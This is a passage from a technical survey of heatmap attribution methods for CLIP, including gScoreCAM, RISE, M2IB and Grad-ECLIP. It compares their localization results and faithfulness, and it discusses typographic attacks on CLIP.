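To choose a box, Subramanian and colleagues added up the heat inside each one and divided by its area raised to the power α. Setting α = 0 favours large boxes, because they collect more heat, while α = 1 compares average heat and can favour a tiny box on a hot spot. They used α = 0.5, so a box with a total heat of 6 and an area of 4 scores 3 and beats a box with a total heat of 20 and an area of 100, which scores 2.

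Their own method, ReCLIP, doesn't use a heatmap. It isolates each box, once by cropping the image and once by blurring everything else, and has CLIP score the results against the phrase. It also applies hand-written rules for relations such as "left of". The table gives the share of phrases for which each method chose the right box, using two CLIP models together:

| Method | RefCOCOg | RefCOCO+, people | RefCOCO+, other objects |
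|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 56.9 | 37.7 |
| ReCLIP | 59.0 | 50.1 | 45.1 |
| Grad-CAM, small boxes removed | 51.3 | 59.7 | 38.6 |
| ReCLIP, small boxes removed | 61.1 | 60.5 | 47.4 |

Grad-CAM does better than ReCLIP only on people, and that advantage disappears once boxes smaller than 5% of the image are removed. The advantage seems to come mostly from avoiding small boxes, since Grad-CAM's α was tuned on a dataset without small targets. On video game images, where the people are much smaller, Grad-CAM found the right person 51.5% of the time and ReCLIP 70.8%.

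Subramanian and colleagues repeated the comparison, without the rules for relations, on ALBEF, a model that computes two image-text scores. The first compares separate image and text vectors, as CLIP does, and the second comes from layers in which image and text tokens interact. On the people in RefCOCO+, Grad-CAM reached 44.6% with the first score and 61.8% with the second, while cropping and blurring reached 45.9% and 51.8%. Grad-CAM may therefore suit models that combine image and text inside the network better than it suits CLIP, which combines them only in the final cosine similarity.

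## ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM: weighting channels by re-scoring masked images

Grad-CAM's gradients measure how the score responds to very small changes in a channel. ScoreCAM makes a much larger change by turning the channel into a mask, so that CLIP receives only the parts of the image where the channel is active. The resulting score becomes the channel's weight. This takes thousands of passes through the image encoder, so gScoreCAM uses gradients to pick 300 promising channels and tests only those.

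### Turning channels into masks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed Score-CAM for ordinary image classifiers because Grad-CAM's weights can mislead. In one example, the channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight covered an animal's head, but showing the network only that region raised the class score less than showing it the regions of two channels with lower weights.

On CLIP's ResNets, ScoreCAM works as follows:

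1. Run CLIP on the image and take the channels Aₖ of the last convolutional block.
2. Enlarge each channel to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by each of these masks, which darkens the image wherever the channel is weak.
4. Compute the score Sₖ of each masked image with the text.
5. Apply a softmax to the scores of all channels and use the results as weights.

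wₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

M(i) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i))

The original algorithm also subtracts the score of a baseline image from every Sₖ, but this has no effect because the softmax cancels any constant. Clipping at zero has no effect either, because positive weights and channels that have passed through a ReLU can't produce the negative totals that are common in Grad-CAM.

Consider again a channel A, with the value 2 on a dog and 0 on the grass, and a channel B, with 1 on the dog and 3 on the grass. After rescaling, mask A shows only the dog and mask B only the grass. Suppose the two masked images have cosines of 0.26 and 0.22 with "dog". The map then depends heavily on whether we multiply the cosines by a scale factor before the softmax, as CLIP does in training:

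| Input to the softmax | Weight of A | Weight of B | Heat on dog | Heat on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| Cosines × 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.05 |

Chen and colleagues, who applied ScoreCAM to CLIP, don't say whether the CLIP scores they used were scaled, but they probably were. In their test of how well the weighted channels overlap with the object, ScoreCAM scored 0.0881, against 0.0380 for equal weights, so its weights can't have been nearly equal.

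ScoreCAM is less prone to inversion than a patch-text map because its weights come from CLIP's actual image-text score. A channel that covers the lawn gets a large weight for "dog" only if CLIP gives a high score to a picture of the lawn alone. But testing channels one at a time can miss combinations, such as a dog that CLIP recognizes only when some of the lawn is visible. A channel active almost everywhere leaves most of the picture visible, so it can score well without being specific to any region. This may be why ScoreCAM's maps tend to cover large areas.

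### Testing only the most promising channels

RN50x16, the ResNet in most of these experiments, has 3,072 channels, so ScoreCAM needs 3,073 forward passes, one to obtain the channels and one for each masked image. gScoreCAM adds a backward pass to find the gradient of the score with respect to each channel. It averages the gradients over all locations, as Grad-CAM does, but uses the averages only to rank the channels. It then applies ScoreCAM to only the top 300.

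gScoreCAM takes 301 forward passes and one backward pass. On an Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, it averages 7.40 seconds per image, compared with 55.75 seconds for ScoreCAM and 0.21 seconds for Grad-CAM.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of channels and also tried 300 random ones. The table shows how often the resulting box matched the object, in %, using the measures described below:

| Channels kept | ImageNet-v2 | COCO |
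|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 49.83 | 15.72 |
| Top 100 | 54.97 | 19.25 |
| Top 200 | 53.75 | 20.50 |
| Top 300 | 56.61 | 20.83 |
| Top 500 | 57.38 | 20.89 |
| Random 300 | 55.12 | 18.55 |

On COCO, 300 random channels do much better than Grad-CAM with all 3,072 channels (11.59%), and choosing the channels by gradient adds only 2.28 points. Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM therefore comes from scoring the masked images. The results on ImageNet-v2 are less consistent, and 300 random channels beat the top 200.

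The ranking works best when it keeps the sign of the gradients. Averaging their absolute values lowers the result on COCO to 20.35%, probably because this also selects channels that reduce the score.

### Finding objects without training on boxes

Chen and colleagues tested the maps with zero-shot object detection, drawing a box around a named object without training on boxes. For COCO and PartImageNet, they split each heatmap into hot and cold regions with Otsu's method, which chooses the cut-off that best separates the two groups of values. They then drew a box around the largest hot region and counted it as correct if its IoU with the human-drawn box was at least 0.5.

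PartImageNet asks for parts of objects, with prompts that join the two names, such as "bird head". For ImageNet-v2, whose photographs mostly show one central object, the measure averages the accuracy at required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using the best cut-off for each. The table includes GAME, a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that traces relevance through a transformer's attention layers. All figures except the number of passes are in %:

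| Method | Image encoder | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | RN50x16 | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 | 1 |
| RISE | RN50x16 | 41.39 | 7.26 | 8.69 | 8,001 |
| ScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 | 3,073 |
| gScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 | 301 |
| GAME | ViT-B/32 | 47.79 | 12.82 | 11.80 | 1 |
| gScoreCAM | ViT-B/32 | 45.26 | 12.73 | 10.67 | 301 |

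ImageNet-v2 is a weak test because a blob in the centre of every image scores 52.5% without using CLIP. gScoreCAM beats the blob by only about four points, and Grad-CAM falls well below it. COCO is harder. Its objects cover 4.9% of the image on average, according to the appendix to *gScoreCAM*, or about seven cells of RN50x16's 12 × 12 grid. The best method gets about four out of five boxes wrong on COCO.

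The 0.4-point lead of gScoreCAM over ScoreCAM on COCO depends on how the researchers draw the boxes. When they replaced Otsu's method with a single cut-off tuned for each saliency method, ScoreCAM scored 20.74% and gScoreCAM 20.27%. With the smaller ResNet RN50x4, gScoreCAM was ahead by just under a point on all three datasets. Since these differences are small, gScoreCAM's main advantage is speed.

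The two methods differ more when Chen and colleagues group the images by object size and number of classes. gScoreCAM has a higher IoU than ScoreCAM when the object covers less than a third of the image, but a lower one when it covers more than two thirds. About 94% of the COCO objects in this test cover less than a third of the image. Every method's IoU falls as the number of classes in an image rises, but gScoreCAM's falls least. Its median IoU is about 0.03 above ScoreCAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 above those of Grad-CAM and GAME.

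gScoreCAM also does better than ScoreCAM and Grad-CAM when the text names the surroundings. On ten kinds of scenery, including grass, sky, sea and road, their average IoUs with RN50x16 were 0.216, 0.190 and 0.141 respectively.

In one COCO photograph, ScoreCAM's map for a tennis racket covers both the racket and the court, while gScoreCAM's covers mainly the racket and gives a much better bounding box. A better box doesn't make the map more faithful to CLIP, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether removing the court lowers the similarity score.

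### Why the method weakens on transformers

With ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM's accuracy on COCO drops to 12.73%, about the same as GAME's. The appendix lists 10.10% for what seems to be the same test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't generalize well to transformers but don't investigate why.

The coarse 7 × 7 grid of ViT-B/32 may be one reason for the drop, since an average COCO object covers only two or three cells. Resolution alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, though, because RN50x4 has a 9 × 9 grid and reaches 22.17% on COCO, more than RN50x16 with its 12 × 12 grid.

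The signs of the channels may matter more. A ResNet channel is zero where its pattern is absent and positive where it is present. The outputs of a transformer layer don't pass through a ReLU, so a channel can mark a dog with a strongly negative value, such as −5 on the dog and 0 elsewhere. Rescaling turns these values into 0 and 1 respectively, so the mask hides the dog and shows everything else. The masked image then gets a low score for "dog", and the channel gets little weight although it separates the dog perfectly. ScoreCAM can't use this channel because that would require a negative weight.

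Attention also mixes content between locations, so a mask may reveal the wrong part of the image.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

A typographic attack misleads a model with written words placed in the image. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described such attacks on CLIP. In its best-known example, CLIP classified a green apple as "Granny Smith" with a probability of 85.6%. When the apple had a paper label with the word "iPod" on it, the probability of "iPod" rose to 99.7% and that of "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1%.

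Chen and colleagues drew gScoreCAM maps for the labelled apple. The map for "Granny Smith" highlighted the apple, the map for "iPod" highlighted the label, and the map for a text describing the background highlighted the background. They conclude that CLIP can distinguish the three, and that it misclassifies the image only because the task requires a single answer for an image with several objects.

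The maps support the claim that different regions drive the two scores, but they don't explain why the word "iPod" outweighs a real apple in a photograph that contains no iPod. If CLIP multiplied its cosines by 100 before the softmax, the probabilities imply that "iPod" scored about 0.07 higher than "Granny Smith" with the label and about 0.05 lower without it. Heatmaps can't show this reversal if each has its own colour scale.

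OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes units in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words. One unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding such strings to a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the photograph as a piggy bank. A written label can therefore activate some of the same features as the object it names.

*Dyslexify* (2025) supports the idea that CLIP keeps track of the writing. Simple classifiers trained on the final class token identified the written word with more than 99% accuracy in every OpenCLIP model tested. The attention layers added this information to the class token. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) attributes the errors to CLIP attending too much to written text. The maps are compatible with this explanation, since CLIP can represent the apple and the word separately and still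 give the word too much weight.

The problem extends beyond one photograph. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26% on average under such attacks.

### Random masks

RISE also scores masked images, but it uses random masks and needs no access to the network's channels or gradients. To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues set each cell of a 7 × 7 grid to 0 or 1 with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly and shift it by a random number of pixels. With N masks Mⱼ and the score Sⱼ of the image under each mask, the heat at location i is

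M(i) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σⱼ Sⱼ Mⱼ(i)

where E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. A location is hot if CLIP's score tends to be high when that location is visible.

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, RISE used 8,000 masks and took 167 seconds per image, yet it did worse than Grad-CAM on COCO and PartImageNet. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that random sampling can leave noise in the background, and CLIP's narrow range of scores may make this worse. Each cell is visible in about 4,000 of the 8,000 masks, give or take 45. If the cosine is about 0.20 under every mask, a cell visible in 45 extra masks gains about 0.002 in heat, as much as a cell that raises the cosine by 0.004 whenever it is visible. In a classifier, class probabilities can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the same noise matters less.

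### Learning how much noise each feature tolerates

M2IB (multi-modal information bottleneck) adds noise inside the network instead of hiding parts of the image. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, insert the noise after a chosen layer of CLIP. Every number z in that layer's output gets its own setting λ between 0 and 1:

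z̃ = λz + σ(1 − λ)ε

Here ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. For each image-text pair, M2IB searches for the settings that maximize

(average cosine of the noisy image vector with the text vector) − β × (information kept)

The method measures the information kept by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the more the distribution of z̃ differs from pure standard noise. For one feature it equals

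½ (λ²z² + s² − 1 − ln s²), where s = σ(1 − λ)

With z = 2 and σ = 1, the penalty is 0 at λ = 0, 0.82 at λ = 0.5 and 3.43 at λ = 0.9. A feature is therefore worth keeping only if adding noise to it would lower the cosine enough to justify the penalty. The heat of a patch is the sum of these penalties over all its features. M2IB can also explain the text, by adding noise to the text encoder and comparing the result with the image vector.

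The search takes 100 forward passes and 1.2 seconds per image-text pair. Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods on photographs from Conceptual Captions, using ViT-B/32. They multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured the average drop in the score and the share of images whose score rose. In a third test, ROAR+, they replaced the quarter of the pixels with the highest heatmap values with a uniform colour, fine-tuned CLIP on the altered images and measured how much its loss increased. A large increase means the removed pixels were useful for training.

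| Method | Drop (lower is better) | Share that rose (%) | ROAR+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.96 | 17.84 | 2.29 |
| RISE | 1.12 | 35.72 | 3.15 |
| GAME | 1.63 | 37.41 | 7.66 |
| M2IB | 1.11 | 41.55 | 10.59 |

RISE does almost as well as M2IB on the drop in score, despite its poor boxes on COCO. However, this measure is easy to do well on, because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect 0.

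M2IB's results depend on β, the noise level σ and the layer. When Wang and colleagues tried 27 combinations for images on a separate sample, ROAR+ ranged from 5.63% to 12.72%, so changing the settings can matter as much as changing the method. A smaller β also enlarges the highlighted area, so its size partly reflects the user's choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and note that M2IB sometimes highlights only part of an object, such as a bridge.

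### A successor without noise

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) objects that M2IB's random noise can make repeated runs differ. It also points out that M2IB's heatmap values are never negative, so they can't mark features that lower the score. In the paper's example, M2IB keeps highlighting a cat's face when the text refers to a dog.

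Their method, NIB (narrowing information bottleneck), learns no noise levels. It multiplies all features of a layer by the same factor λ and raises this factor from 0 to 1. With S as the image-text score, the heat of patch i is

M(i) = Σ_c z_(i,c) ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂z̃_(i,c) dλ, where z̃ = λz

The heats of all tokens add up to the score with the full features minus the score with all features set to zero. If these scores are 0.28 and 0.10, the heats sum to 0.18. This is the formula of integrated gradients, an older attribution method, applied to a hidden layer. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) describes the total as the mutual information lost. But NIB uses the cosine in place of mutual information, so in practice the heats add up to a difference between cosines.

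NIB has no β, but the user still chooses the layer and the number of steps for approximating the integral. Zhu and colleagues use layer 9 and ten steps. On ImageNet, this gives an average drop of 0.90 for images, compared with 1.16 for M2IB. Using layer 3 instead reduces NIB's drop for images to 0.69 but raises its drop for texts from 0.42 to 2.37, so the best layer depends on whether the map explains the image or the text.

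A later comparison on RefCOCO reverses the order of M2IB and NIB. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) measured an average IoU of 14.20% for M2IB, 11.96% for NIB, 10.65% for RISE and 8.89% for Grad-CAM. Their own method, TIB (tempered information bottleneck), reached 16.26%.

TIB is designed to handle text that doesn't fit the image. M2IB is designed to preserve whatever similarity it finds, so it produces a map even for a false caption. ScoreCAM has a similar weakness because its weights add up to 1 even if every masked image scores poorly. TIB adds a small network that estimates how unreliable an image-text pair is, and pairs estimated to be less reliable have less influence on the search. With captions that Huang and colleagues had deliberately altered, TIB's IoU fell to 11.83% and M2IB's to 8.73%.

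## Grad-ECLIP: gradients at the class token's attention output

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image, so it ignores how much attention each patch receives. Grad-ECLIP (gradient-based visual explanation for CLIP) adds a weight for each patch. It works at the last attention step of the image encoder, where the class token collects values from the patches. Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) and extended their experiments a year later. Grad-ECLIP is a different method from ECLIP and involves no training.

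### From the score to a sum over patches

The derivation rewrites CLIP's score as a sum with one term per patch, in four steps:

1. Write the final class token as its starting value plus everything the layers added. Zhao and colleagues keep the attention outputs and leave out the feed-forward steps.
2. Treat the final normalization and the projection P as linear. The score then becomes a sum of partial scores, one per layer. In reality, the normalization divides by a number that depends on the whole token, and the cosine divides by the length of the image vector.
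3. Replace a layer's partial score with a weighted sum of channels, w · o. Here o is the attention output at the class token, and w is the gradient of the score with respect to o. This matches how the score responds to small changes in o, but not its value.
4. Split o into patches. Since o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the class token's attention to patch i and vᵢ is the patch's value, w · o = Σᵢ aᵢ(w · vᵢ). This step is exact for a single attention head.

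Each patch's term is thus aᵢ(w · vᵢ). Zhao and colleagues replace aᵢ with a looser spatial weight λᵢ and set negative results to zero, which gives the map:

M(i) = max(0, Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_(i,c))

Leaving out the feed-forward steps is probably the least harmful of these approximations. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the feed-forward steps with their averages over ImageNet, and accuracy fell only from 70.22% to 67.04%.

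The third step is a bigger problem if we want to read the heats as shares of the score. For example, the function f(o) = o² has slope 6 at o = 3, so the weighted sum is 6 × 3 = 18, but the function's value is 9. CLIP's normalization makes the mismatch worse. As with the image vector in Grad-CAM, the gradient at the final class token has a dot product of zero with the token itself. If we split the token into everything the layers added, the contributions therefore add up to zero whatever the score is, so we can only use the heats to compare patches with each other.

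The same property may help against inverted maps. Let F(vᵢ) be the patch's value after projection, t the text vector, û the image vector scaled to length 1, and S the score. With the linear approximation, w · vᵢ is proportional to

F(vᵢ) · t − S (F(vᵢ) · û)

The first term is the comparison MaskCLIP makes. The second subtracts heat from patches that resemble the image as a whole, which background patches often seem to do. Suppose a dog patch has a dot product of 0.17 with "dog" and 0.3 with the image vector, while a lawn patch has 0.21 and 0.6. With a score of 0.3, the dog patch gets 0.17 − 0.09 = 0.08 and the lawn patch gets 0.21 − 0.18 = 0.03, so the dog patch is now hotter.

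Without the looser weight, aᵢ(w · vᵢ) is an attention weight times its own gradient, which Subramanian and colleagues used as their Grad-CAM baseline for transformers. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Cui and Fan (2026) prove that w · vᵢ equals the gradient of the score with respect to aᵢ, and they got almost identical results when they ran Grad-ECLIP both ways.

### Loosening the attention weights

Zhao and colleagues found that the softmax attention in CLIP's last layer is extremely sparse. A map that uses it as the spatial weight looks much like the raw attention, with a few hot points. They therefore compute the spatial weight λᵢ from the dot products of the class token's query with each patch's key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in the same way as the values of a patch-text map.

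In the following row of four patches, the text is "dog" and the dot products already include the usual scaling:

| | Dog's head | Dog's body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key product | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient times value, w · vᵢ | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Softmax weight | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.00004 |
| Heat with softmax weight | 1.89 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| Rescaled weight λᵢ | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
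| Heat with λᵢ | 2 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat with no spatial weight | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With softmax weights, only the dog's head is visible in the saliency map. The rescaled weights also show the body and still suppress the sky, which would be falsely highlighted without any spatial weight.

The rescaled map is more complete but less accurate about what the class token received. In the example, the class token received about 20 times as much of the head's value as of the body's, yet the body is slightly hotter on the map. The rescaling also exaggerates small differences, as it does in patch-text maps.

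Cui and Fan point out that the released code also scales the query and the keys to length 1 before comparing them, which can change the order of the patches. In their example, the query is (1, 0) and the keys are (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414). CLIP's attention would give the second key more weight because its dot product with the query is larger (1.414 against 0.8). After scaling, the first key has the larger product (0.80 against 0.71).

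Zhao and colleagues tested the spatial weight by removing it:

| Measure | With λᵢ | Without λᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| IMD, ImageNet classification | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| IMD, finding the right COCO image for a caption | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| IMD, finding the right COCO caption for an image | 0.053 | −0.005 |
| Pointing game, ImageNet-S (%) | 88.99 | 83.56 |
| Share of heat inside the object (%) | 59.97 | 44.09 |
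| Mean IoU with the object's mask (%) | 28.69 | 33.14 |

The weight helps most with whole captions. It lowers the IoU because it also reduces heat on the object itself.

Cui and Fan's figures don't show the same gain on ImageNet. Using 1,000 images, they inserted pixels into a blank image and replaced deleted pixels with random values, in steps of 10%. Averaging their ten steps gives an IMD of about 0.16 with the spatial weight and 0.21 without it. They changed the step size, the number of images and the share of each image covered, so it isn't clear why the result reversed, but the benefit evidently depends on the test setup.

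### How many layers to use

The derivation gives one map per layer, and in principle they can be added up. Zhao and colleagues tried this on COCO, separately for the image and the text encoder. For text, the closing marker takes the place of the class token, and each word fragment gets a heat in place of each patch. The table shows the IMD for finding the right image for a caption:

| Last layers used | Image explanation | Text explanation |
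|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 4 | −0.044 | 0.025 |
| 8 | −0.183 | 0.030 |
| 12 | −0.147 | 0.013 |

Grad-ECLIP therefore uses only the last layer for images and the last eight for text. The paper's explanation for the image results is that lower layers carry less meaning and add noise.

That explanation may be true of the lowest layers, but it is less convincing for layers 9 to 11. Gandelsman and colleagues found that almost all of the direct contribution to OpenCLIP's image vector comes from the last four attention layers. Replacing the earlier attention outputs with averages reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last four as well reduced it drastically. A map that measured these contributions well should improve when it includes all four layers, yet Grad-ECLIP's IMD becomes negative. The spatial weights may work poorly outside the last layer, or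 the change to the attention heads described below may do more damage when it affects several layers.

Grad-ECLIP uses the attention-pooling layer in the same way for CLIP's ResNets. Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to an ordinary vision transformer classifier and to BLIP, another vision-language model. The method doesn't directly suit models such as ALBEF, which combine image and text in further attention layers after the encoders.

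*Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies each value in the finished Grad-ECLIP map by 1 + ασ(z), where z combines features at several scales and α sets the strength of the effect. This can increase nonzero values, but a patch that Grad-ECLIP sets to zero stays at zero.

### One attention head instead of twelve

Each of the 12 attention heads in a layer of ViT-B/16 computes its own softmax from 64 channels. To draw a map, Zhao and colleagues run the last layer with a single head, which computes one softmax from all 768 channels. The learned matrices are the same, but the class token receives a different mixture of values.

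If s₁ to s₁₂ are a patch's scaled query-key products in the original heads, its product in the single head is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₂) / √12

The single head thus combines the products from all the heads before the softmax. Suppose a layer has two heads and an image has two patches, one of a dog and one of a lawn. Head A has products of 4 for the dog and 0 for the lawn, so it takes 98% of its content from the dog. Head B has products of 0 for the dog and 3 for the lawn, so it takes 95% of its content from the lawn. Merging the heads gives 4/√2 = 2.83 for the dog and 3/√2 = 2.12 for the lawn. The softmax turns these into weights of 67% and 33%, which apply to the channels of both heads, so head B's channels now take most of their content from the dog instead of the lawn.

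Zhao and colleagues similarly found that, with the original 12 heads, the map for an object also highlighted some of its surroundings, and maps for separate heads highlighted different regions. They infer that the separate softmaxes help CLIP encode context, whereas a single softmax picks out the most important information. They prefer the single head because its maps show the named object more clearly.

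This is a serious drawback for anyone asking whether CLIP uses the background. CLIP's score comes from the 12-head computation, and the maps of that computation showed the context. The single-head map leaves the context out because the network has changed, so a dark background in a Grad-ECLIP map is not good evidence that CLIP ignored the background.

Cui and Fan measured how much the change matters. They classified 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2 with the original CLIP and with versions that had a single head in some layers:

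| Layers with a single head | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.90 | 83.39 |
| Last layer of the image encoder | 2.22 | 5.23 |
| Last layer of the text encoder | 51.93 | 80.50 |
| Last eight layers of the text encoder | 31.29 | 57.38 |

Changing one layer of the image encoder leaves CLIP almost unable to classify images. In a smaller test with two images and their captions, the altered model gave its highest score to an image paired with the wrong caption.

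Cui and Fan conclude that Grad-ECLIP explains a different model from CLIP. They propose two principles, that an explanation should be faithful to the original model and that it should agree with the model's performance. By the second principle, they object that Grad-ECLIP draws clear maps for pairs to which the altered model gives low scores. This objection is weaker than the first, because a heatmap shows where a score comes from, not how high it is. A model could give a dog photograph a low score with "dog" and still respond more to the dog than to anything else in the picture. (Cui and Fan have a stake in the matter, as reviewers had repeatedly asked them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP.)

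Cui and Fan also suggest why a broken model can produce good maps. The product w · vᵢ measures how the score would change if the class token paid more attention to patch i, so it marks where attention would help. The looser weights reduce the influence of where the attention actually goes. To illustrate this, they repeatedly adjusted the single-head model's last attention map to raise the score. As the score improved, a map made from the real attention weights and their gradients also improved, while the looser weights stayed the same.

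The deletion and insertion tests are the main defence of Grad-ECLIP. They must have used ordinary CLIP, because accuracy during insertion on ImageNet averaged 38.4%, far more than a model with about 2% accuracy could reach. Grad-ECLIP is therefore useful for finding regions that matter to the original model, but its derivation no longer explains why it works, because the gradients and attention come from a different computation.

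### What Zhao and colleagues learned about CLIP

Grad-ECLIP produces different maps for different words, including verbs. In one photograph of a skier, the map for "holding" highlights the hands, and the map for "standing" highlights the legs and some sticks standing in the snow. Zhao and colleagues used these maps to study how CLIP handles phrases, attributes and abstract words.

For phrases, they chose 30 images for combinations of an adjective and a noun, and 30 for a verb and a noun. Each image had a base word such as "horse", a word that matched the image, such as "young", and a word that didn't, such as "white". They compared the map for the whole phrase with combinations of the maps for its words. The average cosine similarities were:

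| Combination of word maps | Matching phrases | Mismatched phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.975 and 0.981 | 0.948 and 0.976 |
| Maximum at each location | 0.962 and 0.974 | 0.932 and 0.971 |
| Product | 0.787 and 0.723 | 0.581 and 0.540 |

In each cell, the first number is for adjectives and the second is for verbs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP separates a phrase into concepts and adds up their effects. If no horse in the photograph is white, the map for "white horse" highlights the horses.

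The low values for the product count against the idea that CLIP responds only where both words apply. The evidence for addition in particular is weaker, since the maximum does almost as well. The maps also contain no negative values, which tends to make cosines high, and the maps for mismatched phrases were nearly identical to those for the base word alone. A sum dominated by the noun would therefore resemble the phrase map even if the other word had little effect.

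The Grad-ECLIP paper studies attributes using CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. It takes outlines of the objects in 50 images, drawn by the Segment Anything Model and checked by hand, and compares them with maps for texts such as "red object" or "small object". The average cosine similarity between map and outline was 0.665 for colour, 0.596 for shape, 0.577 for material, 0.465 for size and 0.276 for location. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map matched the sphere on the left.

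Colour also came first on three of the four other measures. Even for colour, however, the correlation between map and outline was only 0.042, so CLIP's maps locate colours imprecisely, though better than other attributes.

To study abstract words, Zhao and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions. They scaled the heat values in each caption so that the most important word had the value 1, then averaged each word's values over the captions. They compared these averages with human ratings of the words' concreteness. More concrete words tended to be more important, and concreteness accounted for about a third of the variation in average importance (r² = 0.32).

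The differences in importance between words could reflect how often CLIP saw each word in training. CLIP's training data are not public, so Zhao and colleagues counted words in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found no obvious relationship between a word's frequency and its importance. But image captions probably mention visible things more often than web pages do, so this doesn't rule out an effect of frequency. The word maps also use eight text layers, the setting in which the single head cut accuracy from 55.90% to 31.29%. Some of the differences between words might therefore come from the altered encoder.

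Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the samples behind these findings are small and that no explanation method is completely faithful.

### Whether the maps help people predict CLIP

Zhao and colleagues also ran a user study with 34 people. Each participant saw ten images, each with two captions, and guessed which caption CLIP would give the higher score. The first five images came without maps, and the other five came with Grad-ECLIP maps for both captions. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without maps to 80.0% with them.

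The paper reports a paired t-test with t(33) = 1.904 and p = 0.032. This p-value fits a one-sided test, which checks only whether the maps help. A two-sided test would give about 0.066, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Practice may account for some of the improvement. The images with maps always came second, after participants had seen examples of CLIP's scores and answered five questions. The researchers varied which images had maps. This controls for image difficulty but not for practice. Participants also didn't see maps from any other method, so the study doesn't show whether Grad-ECLIP helps more than other heatmaps would.

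### Using the maps to train CLIP

CLIP's training matches whole images with whole captions, and Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP to add matches between regions and phrases. Their fine-tuning method needs no human-drawn boxes:

1. Extract phrases that name objects from the caption, such as "black car" and "traffic lights".
2. Draw a Grad-ECLIP map for each phrase.
3. Use the map's values as weights to add up the patch vectors, which gives one vector for the region. The patch vectors come from a last layer without attention, as in MaskCLIP.
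4. Train CLIP to match each region with its own phrase and not with other phrases, while continuing its usual training on whole images and captions.

They fine-tuned EVA-CLIP, a later version of CLIP, on about three million captioned images from Conceptual Captions. They then tested how often the ViT-B/16 model correctly named regions in COCO, where "things" are countable objects and "stuff" means surroundings such as grass and sky. The figures are accuracies in %:

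| Training | Boxes | Masks of things | Masks of stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.4 | 30.6 | 13.9 |
| Whole images only | 42.9 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| Regions from Grad-CAM | 54.2 | 46.5 | 13.2 |
| Regions from MaskCLIP | 54.3 | 47.4 | 17.0 |
| Regions from Grad-ECLIP | 57.3 | 49.3 | 18.3 |

Grad-ECLIP gives the best results, but most of the gain on boxes comes from training on regions, whichever method produces the maps. Compared with training on whole images only, Grad-ECLIP's maps add 14.4 points, and Grad-CAM's maps, which often highlight the background, add 11.3.

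The fine-tuned model also improved a detector's ability to find classes for which it had no bounding boxes in training. Average precision on these classes, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, was 27.4%, compared with 19.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model still matched whole images with captions about as well. On Flickr30k, a dataset of captioned photographs, it ranked the right image first for 72.8% of captions, compared with 72.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.6% before any fine-tuning.

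## Tracing the score back through layers and attention heads

Zhao and colleagues compute Grad-ECLIP's image maps from the last layer alone, but other methods trace the score through several layers. Relevance propagation passes importance from token to token along the attention weights, while decomposition splits the image vector into a sum of contributions from patches and attention heads.

### GAME's update rule

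*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) introduces GAME, a method for many kinds of transformer, including those in which image and text tokens attend to each other. CLIP encodes images and text separately, so applying GAME to it requires only one of the method's rules.

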